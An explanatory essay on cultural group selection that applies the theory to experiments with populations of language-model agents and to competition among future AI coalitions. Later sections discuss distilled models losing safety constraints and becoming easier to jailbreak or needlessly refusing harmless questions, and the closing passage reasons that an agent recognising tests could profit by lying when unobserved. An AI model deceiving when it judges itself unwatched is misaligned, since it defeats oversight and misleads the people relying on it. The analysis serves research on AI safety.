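A norm can come to protect outsiders if they become members of the group. Suppose a person gives up 1 unit of payoff to bring 6 to their own clan and 6 to the clan next door. While the two clans compete, only the 6 that go to the person's own clan count, and group competition favours the norm only if F_ST is at least about 0.17. If the clans merge and compete as one group against others, all 12 count, and an F_ST of about 0.083 is enough. This process may partly explain why Turkana norms discourage raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana, most of whom any one herder will never meet.

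Full mergers are rare, however. In *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, a review of friendly relations between groups, Grueter (2026) notes that the nations of the Iroquois Confederacy fought together but kept their autonomy. Danger from outside can hold such an alliance together, and historians have explained Switzerland's unity this way. But an alliance against a common enemy extends protection only to allies, not to outsiders. Some Yanomamö villages in the Amazon, for example, joined an ally in inviting a third village to a feast and then killing the guests.

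Trade can raise R and so protect people who remain outsiders. The Hupa of California traded acorns to the coastal Yurok for dried seaweed. In Madagascar, Masikoro farmers rely on Vezo fishers for much of their protein, and the Vezo rely on them for manioc and maize. Beheim and Bell argue that where groups depend on each other like this, selection could favour generosity towards outsiders even when F_ST is high.

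Grueter cites a comparison of traditional societies in which communities that traded more food with one another fought less. But people also prefer to trade where they already feel safe, so the comparison does not show that trade caused the peace. Turkana truces, under which communities share grazing and water, usually do not last long. Among modern states, trade between two countries may reduce the risk of war between them, but some research finds that openness to trade with many countries can increase it. Based on the inequality, the reason may be that a country that can buy its grain from ten others loses little by attacking one of them.

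Need alone does not seem to make people treat outsiders much better. In a sample of 98 societies, those that faced frequent food shortages shared more between households, but not beyond the community. But people in societies with well-developed markets tend to treat strangers more impartially. Grueter suggests this is because they meet strangers in many mutually profitable dealings, under rules that limit the risk of being cheated. The inequality can then hold for strangers in general, not just for a few known partners.

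Peace is harder to establish than trade. In Glowacki's account, a raider keeps the status and the cattle, while the victims' relatives may take revenge on anybody in his group. The rest of his group also loses trade and the use of land near the border, which becomes too dangerous. Most people may want peace and still not get it, because a handful of young men can start a war. A group that wants peace has to restrain its own members, and its neighbours must believe that it will.

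Some groups keep peace with their neighbours by punishing members who break it. When about 150 young Daasanach men in southwest Ethiopia planned an attack, the older men beat them with sticks until they gave up. An elder of the nearby Erbore described handing over "one of our sons" for their enemies to kill, so that peace could return. A group can also pay livestock, a less drastic way to show that a killer acted against its wishes.

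Even with such customs, peace often fails. In August 2011, Daasanach and Hamar elders met twice, buried weapons and slaughtered sheep to seal a peace. Government officials promised to prosecute offenders. On 17 September, a Daasanach man shot and killed a Hamar man at a watering hole the two peoples were sharing. A week later, five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach herder in revenge.

Glowacki argues that groups caught in such cycles often need an outside shock to escape, most commonly the arrival of a state. States have often used violence against the people they took over, but raids between those people usually became much rarer. The state makes retaliation more certain and carries it out in place of the victims' relatives. Glowacki also observes that the same leaders and sanctions that let a group keep a peace let it organise larger wars.

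Many societies with a reputation for peacefulness are simply weak. The Semai of Malaysia teach their children to fear strangers, and one Semai man said that if they had weapons, they would drive the Malays off their land. Their restraint depends on the strength of others, which is also partly why the Rendille are friendly towards the Samburu. Mergers, trade and peacemaking protect people who have joined the group, have something to offer or can hit back, but they don't explain a norm of protecting people who can't join, offer anything or hit back.

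### Norms that travel with others

Some of these norms have nevertheless lasted a long time and cost a great deal. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years in the nineteenth century. The Africans it protected could do little to reward or punish Britain. As the leading industrial power of the time, Britain could afford a policy that did nothing for its competitive position.

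Cultural group selection allows for this, because groups spread their norms in bundles, as the Nuer did when they absorbed Dinka families. Handley and Mathew point out that people learn many norms from the same neighbours, so norms that do nothing for the group occur alongside norms that help it. For a bundle, the condition compares the total cost with the total benefit:

F_ST > (c₁ + c₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …)

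Suppose honesty among members takes 1 unit from the individual and gives the group 20, while restraint towards helpless outsiders takes 0.5 and gives the group nothing. Restraint could never spread alone. Bundled with honesty, it can spread where F_ST is 0.1, because the two norms together need an F_ST of only 0.075 (1.5/20).

However, honesty alone needs only 0.05, so a group that keeps the honesty and drops the restraint will do better still, by an amount that depends on the size of the burden. With a baseline payoff of 10, each member gets 10 in a group with neither norm, 28.5 in a group with both, and 29 in a group that is honest but unrestrained. If groups grow in proportion to these payoffs, the group with both norms outgrows the group with neither almost threefold in one generation. The honest but unrestrained group outgrows the group with both so slowly that it needs about 40 generations,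 or 1,000 years, to double its relative size.

A norm that burdens a group only slightly can therefore persist for centuries alongside one that benefits it greatly, if rivalry between groups is the only pressure on it. The greater danger is that members will drop the burdensome norm themselves. They can see that sparing helpless outsiders brings them nothing, and they can abandon that rule within a few years while still punishing lies to one another. The two norms probably survive together longest where people cannot easily separate them. A religion may present honesty and mercy as commands of the same god. The generosity of the Borana towards other peoples is perhaps an example. People may also suspect that a man who deceives strangers will deceive his friends, so that he suffers within his own group for how he treats outsiders.

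Harmful norms can spread in the same way. A conquering people may spread a cruel initiation rite along with the military organisation that won its wars. Once enforcement makes such a norm stable, competition removes it only if a rival group without it does better.

Norms that encourage raiding can be hard to abandon. In one Turkana area, raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. The herders know this, and their elders keep trying to negotiate peace, but the prevailing norms still encourage men to raid other peoples. Suppose two neighbouring peoples get 10 each if neither raids and 6 each if both do. If only one raids, it gets 11 and the other gets 4. Both would be better off at peace, but if one stops raiding alone, it falls from 6 to 4 while its rival rises from 6 to 11. Competition between them therefore preserves the raiding.

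Handley and Mathew regard this as strong evidence for cultural group selection, because norms that people chose for their own benefit would protect them from so many deaths. Glowacki argues that raiding benefits some of them, including some who do not raid. Elders in East African herding societies often receive a share of the captured animals, so they have a reason to encourage young men to raid. The two explanations differ on whether raiding makes a people more successful than its neighbours. Glowacki finds only mixed evidence that small societies fight over resources, and notes that the winners often do not take the losers' land. If raiding brings a people no lasting advantage, the norm survives because it benefits the raiders and the elders, while the rest of their people bear the losses.

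## Experiments with competing populations of language-model agents

Since 2024, researchers have put populations of AI agents through many generations of competition. They can rerun these experiments to see whether the same norms win again, which is impossible with human history, such as that of the Turkana and their raiding norms. The agents run on language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. One generation often passes a written instruction to the next, so researchers can read the norms that survive. However, most of these experiments contain only part of cultural group selection, because they have either inheritance or rival groups but not both.

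### Selection without rival groups

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 12 agents played a game where a donor could give up part of its holdings and the recipient got double that amount. The top-earning half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, giving rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. Each population was a single group of agents running on the same model, so a generous population could grow richer than a selfish one but could not displace it.

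Cooperation among GPT-4o agents does not always decline. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a different game with their neighbors in a network and passed on their instructions for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, though its stability depended on the shape of the network.

A more basic difficulty is that instructions can change merely because a language model keeps rewriting them. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, point out that Vallinder and Hughes could not separate this drift from selection. Their own experiment therefore included a neutral control. The 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they had a hard sum to solve. An agent that went bankrupt was replaced by a new one, whose instructions were rewritten from those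 of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the control, two agents chosen at random dropped out each round.

Agents began with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer, so they had to get at least 80% of their sums right to break even. In the other, wrong answers brought no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote 310 tokens, the average at the start, went bankrupt in its fifth round.

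| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens written, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 383 |

Accuracy also rose in the control. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone tended to make the instructions more thorough. The fines may therefore account for only about half of the rise from 37% to 94%. The collapse in accuracy under token charges is clearer evidence of an effect, because accuracy tended to rise in the control.

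Working carefully in that second market was like following a costly norm that nobody enforced. Careful work would have benefited whoever needed the answer, but only the agent bore the cost. By the end, instructions included "You are a silent calculator". The agents never learned the market's rules or their own results, so none of them could have decided to work less carefully. Selection among individuals was enough to produce the change. The experiment had no groups that could have gained from their members' care, so it shows the individual-level selection that such groups would have to overcome.

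### Copying the assistants that earn most

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents in groups. They simulated 512 people, each with an AI assistant acting for them, for example in using an online service that slows down for everybody when too many assistants use it heavily. Each person chooses one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish.

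The researchers asked each model to describe strategies that fitted words such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic", then to turn each description into a computer program. The programs, not the models, played the games, which lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 unit and adds 2 to a pot that the group shares equally. In the collective risk game, everybody receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, players harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows.

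Every generation, users played four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user, picked at random from the whole population, and copied that person's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

Payoffs ranged from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible), and β set the strength of selection. At the standard β of 1, a user had a 50% chance of copying someone with an equal payoff, and a user with a payoff of 0 had a 73% chance of copying someone with a payoff of 1. A user's attitude and choice of model each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Users inherited model and attitude together, and anyone who switched received a fresh program of the new kind.

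The table gives averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff a group could reach and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Welfare | Collective users | With selection four times weaker | With selection four times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% | 53% | 18% |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% | 23% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% | 26% | 24% |
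| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | 24% | 3% |
| Common resource | 4 | 91% | 56% | 61% | 12% |
| Common resource | 64 | 15% | 19% | 36% | 6% |

Large groups did badly in all three games, but small groups did better in the public goods and common resource games. Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason. Small groups more often consist entirely of Collective users, and such groups may do well enough to make up for what Collective users lose in mixed groups. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 random groups of four is entirely Collective, whereas a random group of 64 almost never is.

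### Whether group selection explains the small groups

The condition F_ST > c/b makes it possible to check this reading for the public goods game. If a share p of all users contribute, the variance between random groups of n is p(1 − p)/n, out of a total of p(1 − p). This gives the figure already used for random groups:

F_ST = 1/n

Here b is 2 and c is 1, so contributing can spread only if F_ST is above 0.5. F_ST is 0.25 in groups of four and about 0.016 in groups of 64, so people who always contribute should lose out at both sizes. For each unit a contributor gives up, he gets back half a unit in a group of four and about 3% of a unit in a group of 64.

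Random changes of attitude would not keep many such people in the population either. On the payoff scale from 0 to 1, someone who always contributes scores 0.25 lower than someone who never does in groups of four, and 0.33 lower in groups of 64. With the simulation's rates of copying and random change, either gap would leave only about 2% contributing. The actual share of Collective users was 40% with groups of four and 11% with groups of 64, so Collective programs cannot have contributed every time while Selfish ones always refused.

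Most programs reacted to what the others had done. Gemini's Collective programs came closest to a rule of contributing in the first round and afterwards only if all three other players had just contributed. A free rider among three people who follow this rule earns 2.5 units in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, or 21.5 in total. Following the rule would have earned him 40. A follower earns half a unit less than by free riding if anyone else in the group does not contribute, but 18.5 more if everyone else follows the rule. Even in random groups of four, following the rule therefore earns more on average than free riding once about 30% of users follow it. In groups of 64, where one free rider is enough to make everyone else stop contributing, about 95% must follow it.

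This partly supports Willis and colleagues. Within a mixed group the free rider still earns more than the rule-followers, so the rule can spread only because groups made up entirely of rule-followers do so well. Under the Price equation, that is selection between groups. But this selection depends on players reacting to one another over 20 rounds, which the simple condition leaves out. The groups were formed at random and broke up after every game. None grew, collapsed, attracted members or served as a model for another.

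Weak selection also explains part of the result. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, random changes would keep the Collective share around 50%, so 40% is a modest decline and does not show that payoffs favoured Collective users. An average disadvantage of roughly 0.004 on the payoff scale would produce this decline, compared with about 0.04 for the 11% share in large groups. Stronger selection lowered the share to 18%, when it should have raised it if competition had been sustaining Collective users in this game.

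Willis and colleagues also had every user play 16 games per generation instead of 4, which reduces the influence of lucky groupings on each user's average payoff. The results hardly changed. This is a weak test of their claim that selection between groups acts on such luck, because at a β of 1 the chance of copying rises almost linearly with the difference in payoffs. Only expected payoffs then matter, and playing more games does not change them.

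In the common resource game, users in small groups have a direct reason to hold back, because heavy harvesting shrinks the stock they depend on. By the game's formulas, someone who always harvests heavily while three others always hold back earns only about 15% more over 20 rounds than if all four had held back. In a group of 64, he would earn nearly twice as much. This incentive in small groups may be why the Collective share exceeded 50% under weak and standard selection.

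Under the strongest selection, 87% of users in that game's small groups had a Selfish Gemini assistant, yet welfare reached 94%. Gemini's Selfish programs did well together in small groups, so a population could still show restraint after losing its assistants labelled Collective. The share of Collective users is therefore a poor measure of whether a cooperative norm survived.

The three models are small and inexpensive, and the researchers kept their reasoning effort low. Larger models might write programs that detect free riders sooner or exploit others better, so the exact shares do not carry over to other models, although the arithmetic of groups does. Agents that make decisions during play, rather than writing a program beforehand, may also behave differently as their numbers grow. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found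 that interaction among language models can magnify individual biases or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects do not change steadily with group size. Such effects cannot explain the results of Willis and colleagues, whose programs were fixed before play, but they make those results a less reliable guide to agents that decide during play.

### One group or many

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had models play live in groups of six. Each player had 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, every player risked losing what it had kept. The researchers tested one model from each of five companies (Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5), then used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if users copied those who earned more.

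When the whole population was one group of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. The lowest contributor always does best within a group, and with only one group there is no variation between groups to offset this. At a 90% risk of loss, groups reached the target in 47% of games with copying, compared with 76% when a model was picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Gemini contributed exactly its fair share and reached the target in every game it played with copies of itself.

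The change appeared once the population had seven or eight members, but it disappeared when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models. As in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users inherited a choice of model and the groups did not compete. Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk and contributing helped nobody, so some of the apparent cooperation in such games may be habit.

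Huynh and colleagues also describe the most direct test of group selection on language models so far, by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues (2026). Instructions that evolved under selection among individuals collapsed into defection, while those that evolved under selection among groups stayed cooperative. This matches the theory, but the experimenters supplied the selection between groups, and the test does not show whether ordinary users and firms would do the same.

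### Teams with a common score

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) applies to language-model agents the idea that repeated interaction and rivalry between groups promote cooperation best when combined. Six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. In one version, every agent played every other and tried to maximise its personal score. In another, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. In the third, agents played both teammates and rivals and tried to maximise both their personal and team scores.

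| Share of cooperative moves | Repeated dealings only | Rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined version. The exception, Cogito, also showed the weakest understanding of the game when the researchers questioned it.

The agents' instructions may be enough to explain the increase. In the combined version, two of an agent's five opponents were teammates, and cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total. In the version with rivalry alone, every opponent was a rival. Tonini and Galke found that most of the increase came from cooperation within teams. Agents in the combined version also cooperated more in the first round of a match, before they knew who the opponent was, but they had a two-in-five chance of helping their own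 team, compared with no chance in the version with rivalry alone.

The teams competed for the higher score, but no team replaced another and no agent inherited anything. The experiment therefore tests how agents respond to a shared goal, as Puurtinen and Mappes's did with students, not whether selection produces cooperation. It also had no condition with neither repeated interaction nor rivalry, so it cannot show that the two together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The models are small, with about 14 billion parameters each, and Cogito's results suggest that other models may not behave the same way.

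### Choosing institutions and making norms

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in which people choose between a community with rewards and punishments and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could switch communities before each one. The payoffs were the same as in the human version. An agent earned 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed or punished, and 52 if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished.

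| | Chose sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 37.0 |

GPT-4o and Llama mostly chose the community with sanctions, as people eventually did, but used them differently. People punished more than they rewarded, while GPT-4o only rewarded. A reward moves a token from one agent to another without changing the group's total, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total. Models trained to reason at length before answering tended to contribute less. The o3-mini agents punished almost as often as they rewarded, and they earned less than if nobody had contributed.

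The communities competed for members, but the agents inherited nothing and remembered only the last five rounds. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, so it would be rash to conclude that reasoning makes models selfish. The habitual contributions that Huynh and colleagues observed suggest that newer models behave differently.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents make their own norms. The agents fished a common lake without knowing how their catch would affect its future. They could punish one another, see how well others were doing, and propose and vote on a rule in plain language. The winning rule guided everyone in the next round. A society collapsed when the fish ran out or an agent starved, and each run lasted at most 50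 rounds.

In fishing simulations with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, societies of agents that could neither vote nor see others' results lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only see others' results lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Copying successful neighbours helped little, probably because the agents that catch the most fish today are often the ones emptying the lake, and copying has the same weakness among people.

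Each society had no rival groups, and the same agents carried its rule from round to round. However, societies running on different models settled on different rules under identical conditions, so differences between groups might come from the models. DeepSeek-R1 cautiously raised its fishing targets late in the game, while GPT-4o hardly changed them. If firms' agents ran on different models, their groups could start out with different norms, but if most firms used the same model, there might be little variation between groups for competition to act on.

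### Taking on a group's norms

Differences between groups last only if newcomers adopt the practices of the group they join. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models do this. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names divided points among one another for ten rounds. Each agent then had 10 points to keep or divide between a member of its own group and an outsider.

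The group's name alone produced only about two points of favouritism. A history of play added 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and agents extended the favouritism to strangers who carried the same group name. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones, and the agents followed whatever their group appeared to do. Favouritism almost vanished when agents had seen everyone share equally, and all 15 models favoured the other group when they had seen their own group do so.

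Such conformity would help to preserve differences between groups, as it does in Mesoudi's model of human migration. When Chen told agents that they had joined another group, those on 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. But when agents were offered a free transfer to other groups, some of them richer, those on eight models never accepted, and those on six others accepted at most a tenth of the time. The groups did not compete for survival, and no generation replaced another, so the experiment tests only whether agents can hold and pass on a group's norm.

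It also shows that results from older models can be a poor guide to how newer ones behave. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the most recent large models that Chen tested, split their points evenly in live play and never developed the favouritism that most of the other models did. But Astra's and Sonnet's fairness depended on the fairness of those around them, and after an invented history in which each group favoured itself, they favoured their own side by nearly six points. Opus favoured its own group by less than one point after the same history, though it readily copied generosity towards outsiders. Groups of agents like Opus would be slow to adopt a parochial norm, even one that helped them against their rivals.

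## Whether group competition would protect constraints among future AI agents

In these experiments, researchers decided what the agents inherited and how they competed. Outside the laboratory, companies, governments and perhaps the agents themselves will decide both. The competitors may be coalitions, meaning sets of agents that act together and gain or lose together. The agents in a coalition might be copies of one model. For example, one bank's 10,000 customer-service agents could form a coalition, and a rival bank's agents another.

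Coalitions of AI agents could meet some of the conditions for cultural group selection far better than human tribes do. Such selection would help preserve honesty among members, but it would do little to preserve a constraint that doesn't benefit the coalition.

### When every member is a copy

Members of a human group differ because each has learned from different people, whereas copies of one model with the same instructions start out identical. If 99% of agents in one coalition are honest with their colleagues and 1% are in another of equal size, F_ST is 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for attitudes in neighbouring countries. Honesty that takes 1 unit from an agent would then spread if it brought the coalition 1.05 units. Between neighbouring countries, it would have to bring the group about 15.

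If all the members of each coalition are alike, F_ST is 1. An honest coalition then has no free riders, so the within-group term of the Price equation disappears and leaves

w̄ Δp̄ = (b − c)V_B

Honesty within a coalition therefore spreads whenever its benefit to the coalition exceeds its burden. But this does not protect a constraint like the used-car dealer's refusal to deceive buyers who could never find out, because the benefit to the coalition, b, is then 0.

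Shulman (2010) worked through an early version of this idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He considered emulations, software models of human brains that could do a person's work. All copies of a saved emulation begin with the same motives, which their owners could check by staging situations and observing the software directly. The owners could then delete each copy after a short time, before experience changed its values, and start a fresh one. Shulman called groups whose members accept such sacrifices superorganisms. He expected them to dominate an unregulated market, because competition would push wages down to the price of computing, and even a modest gain in productivity would let them outbid everyone else.

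The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain at large scale. Values tend to be more uniform within a brain or a team than within a species or a nation. Agents that adapt to different jobs may come to value different things, and finding and removing these differences could take a lot of resources. A superorganism that makes only short-lived copies of one mind avoids the problem but loses the improvements specialists would have made. Hanson thought property rights and contracts could achieve most of the same coordination with fewer resources. He accepted that workers trained for one range of tasks might all be copies that share values.

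If Hanson is right, F_ST will be close to 1 only for small coalitions, such as one firm's accountants. A large coalition will contain many kinds of agent, and its owners may select among them. For example, a company might keep copying the instructions of whichever sales agents close the most deals. If those agents are slightly dishonest, their dishonesty will spread inside the coalition. Such selection can be quick. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for the tokens they wrote, the final population after 25 rounds descended from a single founder in 8 of 10 runs.

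Competition between coalitions would also have little variation to act on if rivals all used the same company's model and the same rules. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects more variety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that individuals, companies and armies will adapt models to their own needs, and that groups of specialists can outperform uniform ones. But specialists add variety inside a coalition, which would lower F_ST if they also differ in their values.

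### Exact copies that owners can edit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that competition for limited resources is not enough for evolution to produce complex designs. Traits must also pass accurately down many generations, with frequent births and deaths. Corporations compete, and incompetent ones go bankrupt, but a corporation's character depends largely on its senior people, who cannot be copied when it creates a subsidiary.

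AI agents remove that obstacle. A firm run by an AI could copy its chief executive exactly, along with its instructions and training documents. A value could then pass unchanged through thousands of generations. However, the same files are easy to edit. An owner who finds that a rule against deception reduces sales can delete it from the instructions in a minute. A rule in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is harder to remove, but further training can weaken it.

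One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that evolution can have dramatic effects without producing anything complex. The reader imagined microscopic machines that copy themselves until a circuit stops them. A single machine that lost the circuit could start a runaway population. An AI agent's constraint resembles that circuit because one edit can remove it, while developing a new skill may take many generations.

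Yudkowsky also described a safeguard that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had suggested for such machines. Designers would encrypt the copying instructions so that changing a single bit scrambled the whole set, and an altered machine could not pass on its alteration. AI developers might similarly build hardware that runs an agent only if its weights and rules carry a valid digital signature. This would stop accidental changes and tampering by outsiders, but whoever controls the signature could still alter the agent, and rivals could refuse to use the system.

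### A handicap of 1% a generation

Suppose two coalitions start at the same size, and one has a constraint that slows its growth by 1% a generation. When its rival doubles, it grows by a factor of only 1.98. After n generations, its size as a fraction of its rival's is

0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 37% after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. The table shows how much the result depends on the size of the handicap, whether the constraint brings any benefit in return, and how long competition lasts.

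| Constrained coalition's size relative to its rival | After 100 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% handicap, nothing in return | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% handicap, half of it paid back through customers' trust | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% handicap, nothing in return | 90% | 61% |
| 1% handicap, competition ends after 20 generations | 82% | 82% |

The constrained coalition may still be growing fast, and its members may be doing well. But its share of resources and influence is shrinking, which is dangerous if its rival can use its greater size to exclude or attack the coalition.

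The time this takes depends on the length of a generation. Shulman cites the possibility of an economy of emulations doubling every few weeks. If a generation lasts three weeks, 100 generations take less than six years and 500 take about 29. With human generations of 25 years, they take 2,500 and 12,500 years.

A burden makes a group fall further and further behind only if it reduces growth. Britain gave up nearly 2% of its national income each year to suppress the slave trade. A country that covers such an expense by consuming less, while investing as much as before, gives up 2% of its income each year but still grows as fast. An AI coalition could do the same. If it and its rival each reinvest 90% of their income and spend 10% on their own purposes, the constrained coalition can take its 1% burden out of the 10% and grow as fast as the rival.

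In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can gain power by the same methods as anyone else and then use it for better ends. He thinks the assumption may fail. Agents that refuse to lie or steal cannot copy a rival's lies and thefts. The strategy also works only against rivals that want to spend something themselves, and some might value growth for its own sake and never stop to spend anything. Carlsmith imagines one that burns up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, which even an agent that wanted the galaxy only for making paperclips would consider a waste.

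Hendrycks expects competition to produce agents of this kind. He argues that if AIs can rewrite their own values, those that care only about spreading will outcompete the rest, a process he calls fitness convergence. The direction is plausible, but the table shows that the speed could vary enormously. A constrained coalition with a 0.1% handicap would still be more than half the size of its rival after 500 generations, which may be long enough for the two to reach an agreement.

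### When only a few coalitions compete

In human history, competition could act on thousands of clans and tribes, but a handful of coalitions might dominate an AI economy. Luck would then matter much more. Suppose that, in the example of the 1% handicap, each coalition's growth also varies randomly by about 10% a generation because of lawsuits, chip shortages or useful inventions. The constrained coalition would have about a 24% chance of being the larger of the two after 100 generations, and about a 6% chance after 500. With a thousand coalitions of each kind, luck would largely average out.

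Luck also affects which constraints exist at the start. If each coalition has a one-in-ten chance of starting with a particular constraint, at least one of a thousand coalitions will almost certainly have it. With four coalitions, there is a 66% chance that none will.

Hanson thinks that having too few competing groups is itself dangerous. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that human cultures have become fewer, change faster and face weaker selection than they did centuries ago. As a result, he says, their norms may drift in ways that threaten the cultures' survival, with falling fertility one likely consequence. He expects selection among digital minds to be much stronger. Because their numbers could grow faster than the economy, wages would fall to subsistence, and badly adapted groups could once again fail. He is less sure whether their cultures would vary more. Cheap travel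 and communication favour a single world culture, but groups might respond to the arrival of digital minds in different ways.

A constraint that burdens its holders is more likely to survive when selection is weak. Strong and lasting selection would probably remove it, whereas drift might or might not. If a single coalition took over completely, its values would face no outside competition and could last a very long time, whether they were good or bad.

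Hanson and Hendrycks both expect competition to reshape AI values, but they disagree about whether to allow it. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that capitalism among AIs will restore the selection pressure that human cultures have lost, but worries that laws tying AIs to human values would prevent this. Hendrycks wants people to weaken the selection because he thinks it would eventually eliminate every value except success in spreading.

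One reader asked Hanson why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. This objection is strong where a constraint protects humans without benefiting AIs, because the selection Hanson hopes for would work against it.

### Copying the skill without the constraint

AI developers can copy a successful rival by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student may acquire the teacher's skill without its constraints.

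*DART* (2026) reports a case of this, in which researchers used distillation to teach a model to judge when differences between demographic groups justify treating people differently. The student learned to reason about such cases but did not acquire the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. The researchers hypothesize that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge but lose implicit constraints. Their full method added stages to audit and repair the student, and the resulting model judged 69% of cases correctly, compared with 39% for the original model. Its answers were also less toxic. Developers who want to restore what distillation loses may therefore be able to do so.

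A student model can also lose constraints it already had. According to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families better at those tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Even a deliberate attempt to copy a constraint can fail. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training student models on a teacher's safe refusals made them easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Only about 3% of such attempts worked on the teacher, and the researchers suspect that distillation magnified its small weaknesses.

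*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found more encouraging evidence that models distilled from a reasoning teacher protect private information better than ordinary models. In one difficult test, they leaked it 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. But they also refused to answer 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with less than 1%, so distillation had made them more cautious without making them better at judging when caution was appropriate.

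Constraints may also pass from teacher to student without anyone intending it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) follows up 2025 experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues, in which student models picked up a teacher's hidden traits from unrelated data. Cloud's team did not find this effect when teacher and student came from different base models. A constraint might therefore spread along with a skill between coalitions whose models share a base model, but not to a rival whose models have a different one.

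When a rival copies a constrained coalition's skill but not its constraints, the effect on the coalition depends on why customers chose it. If they chose it because they trusted it, the rival does not gain that trust by copying the skill. If they chose it only for its skill, the rival can offer the same service without being held back by the constraints.

### Inspection and deception

Finding out who breaks a constraint could be easier with AI agents than with people. Inspectors could test copies of an agent a thousand times in a situation where it seems to be unobserved and would gain by breaking the constraint, which is impossible with a person. Where agents write their strategies as code, as in the experiment by Willis and colleagues, developers can also read the code and reject dangerous strategies before anyone uses them.

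Tests of this kind could even deter lies that no customer would discover. In the earlier example, a lie gains 1 unit and loses 15 if discovered. Suppose that one in ten apparent opportunities to lie is a test. An agent that cannot recognise tests then faces a 10% chance of discovery, so lying loses more than it gains on average. But if the agent recognises half of the tests, only about 5% of the opportunities that seem real to it are tests, and lying gains more than it loses on average.

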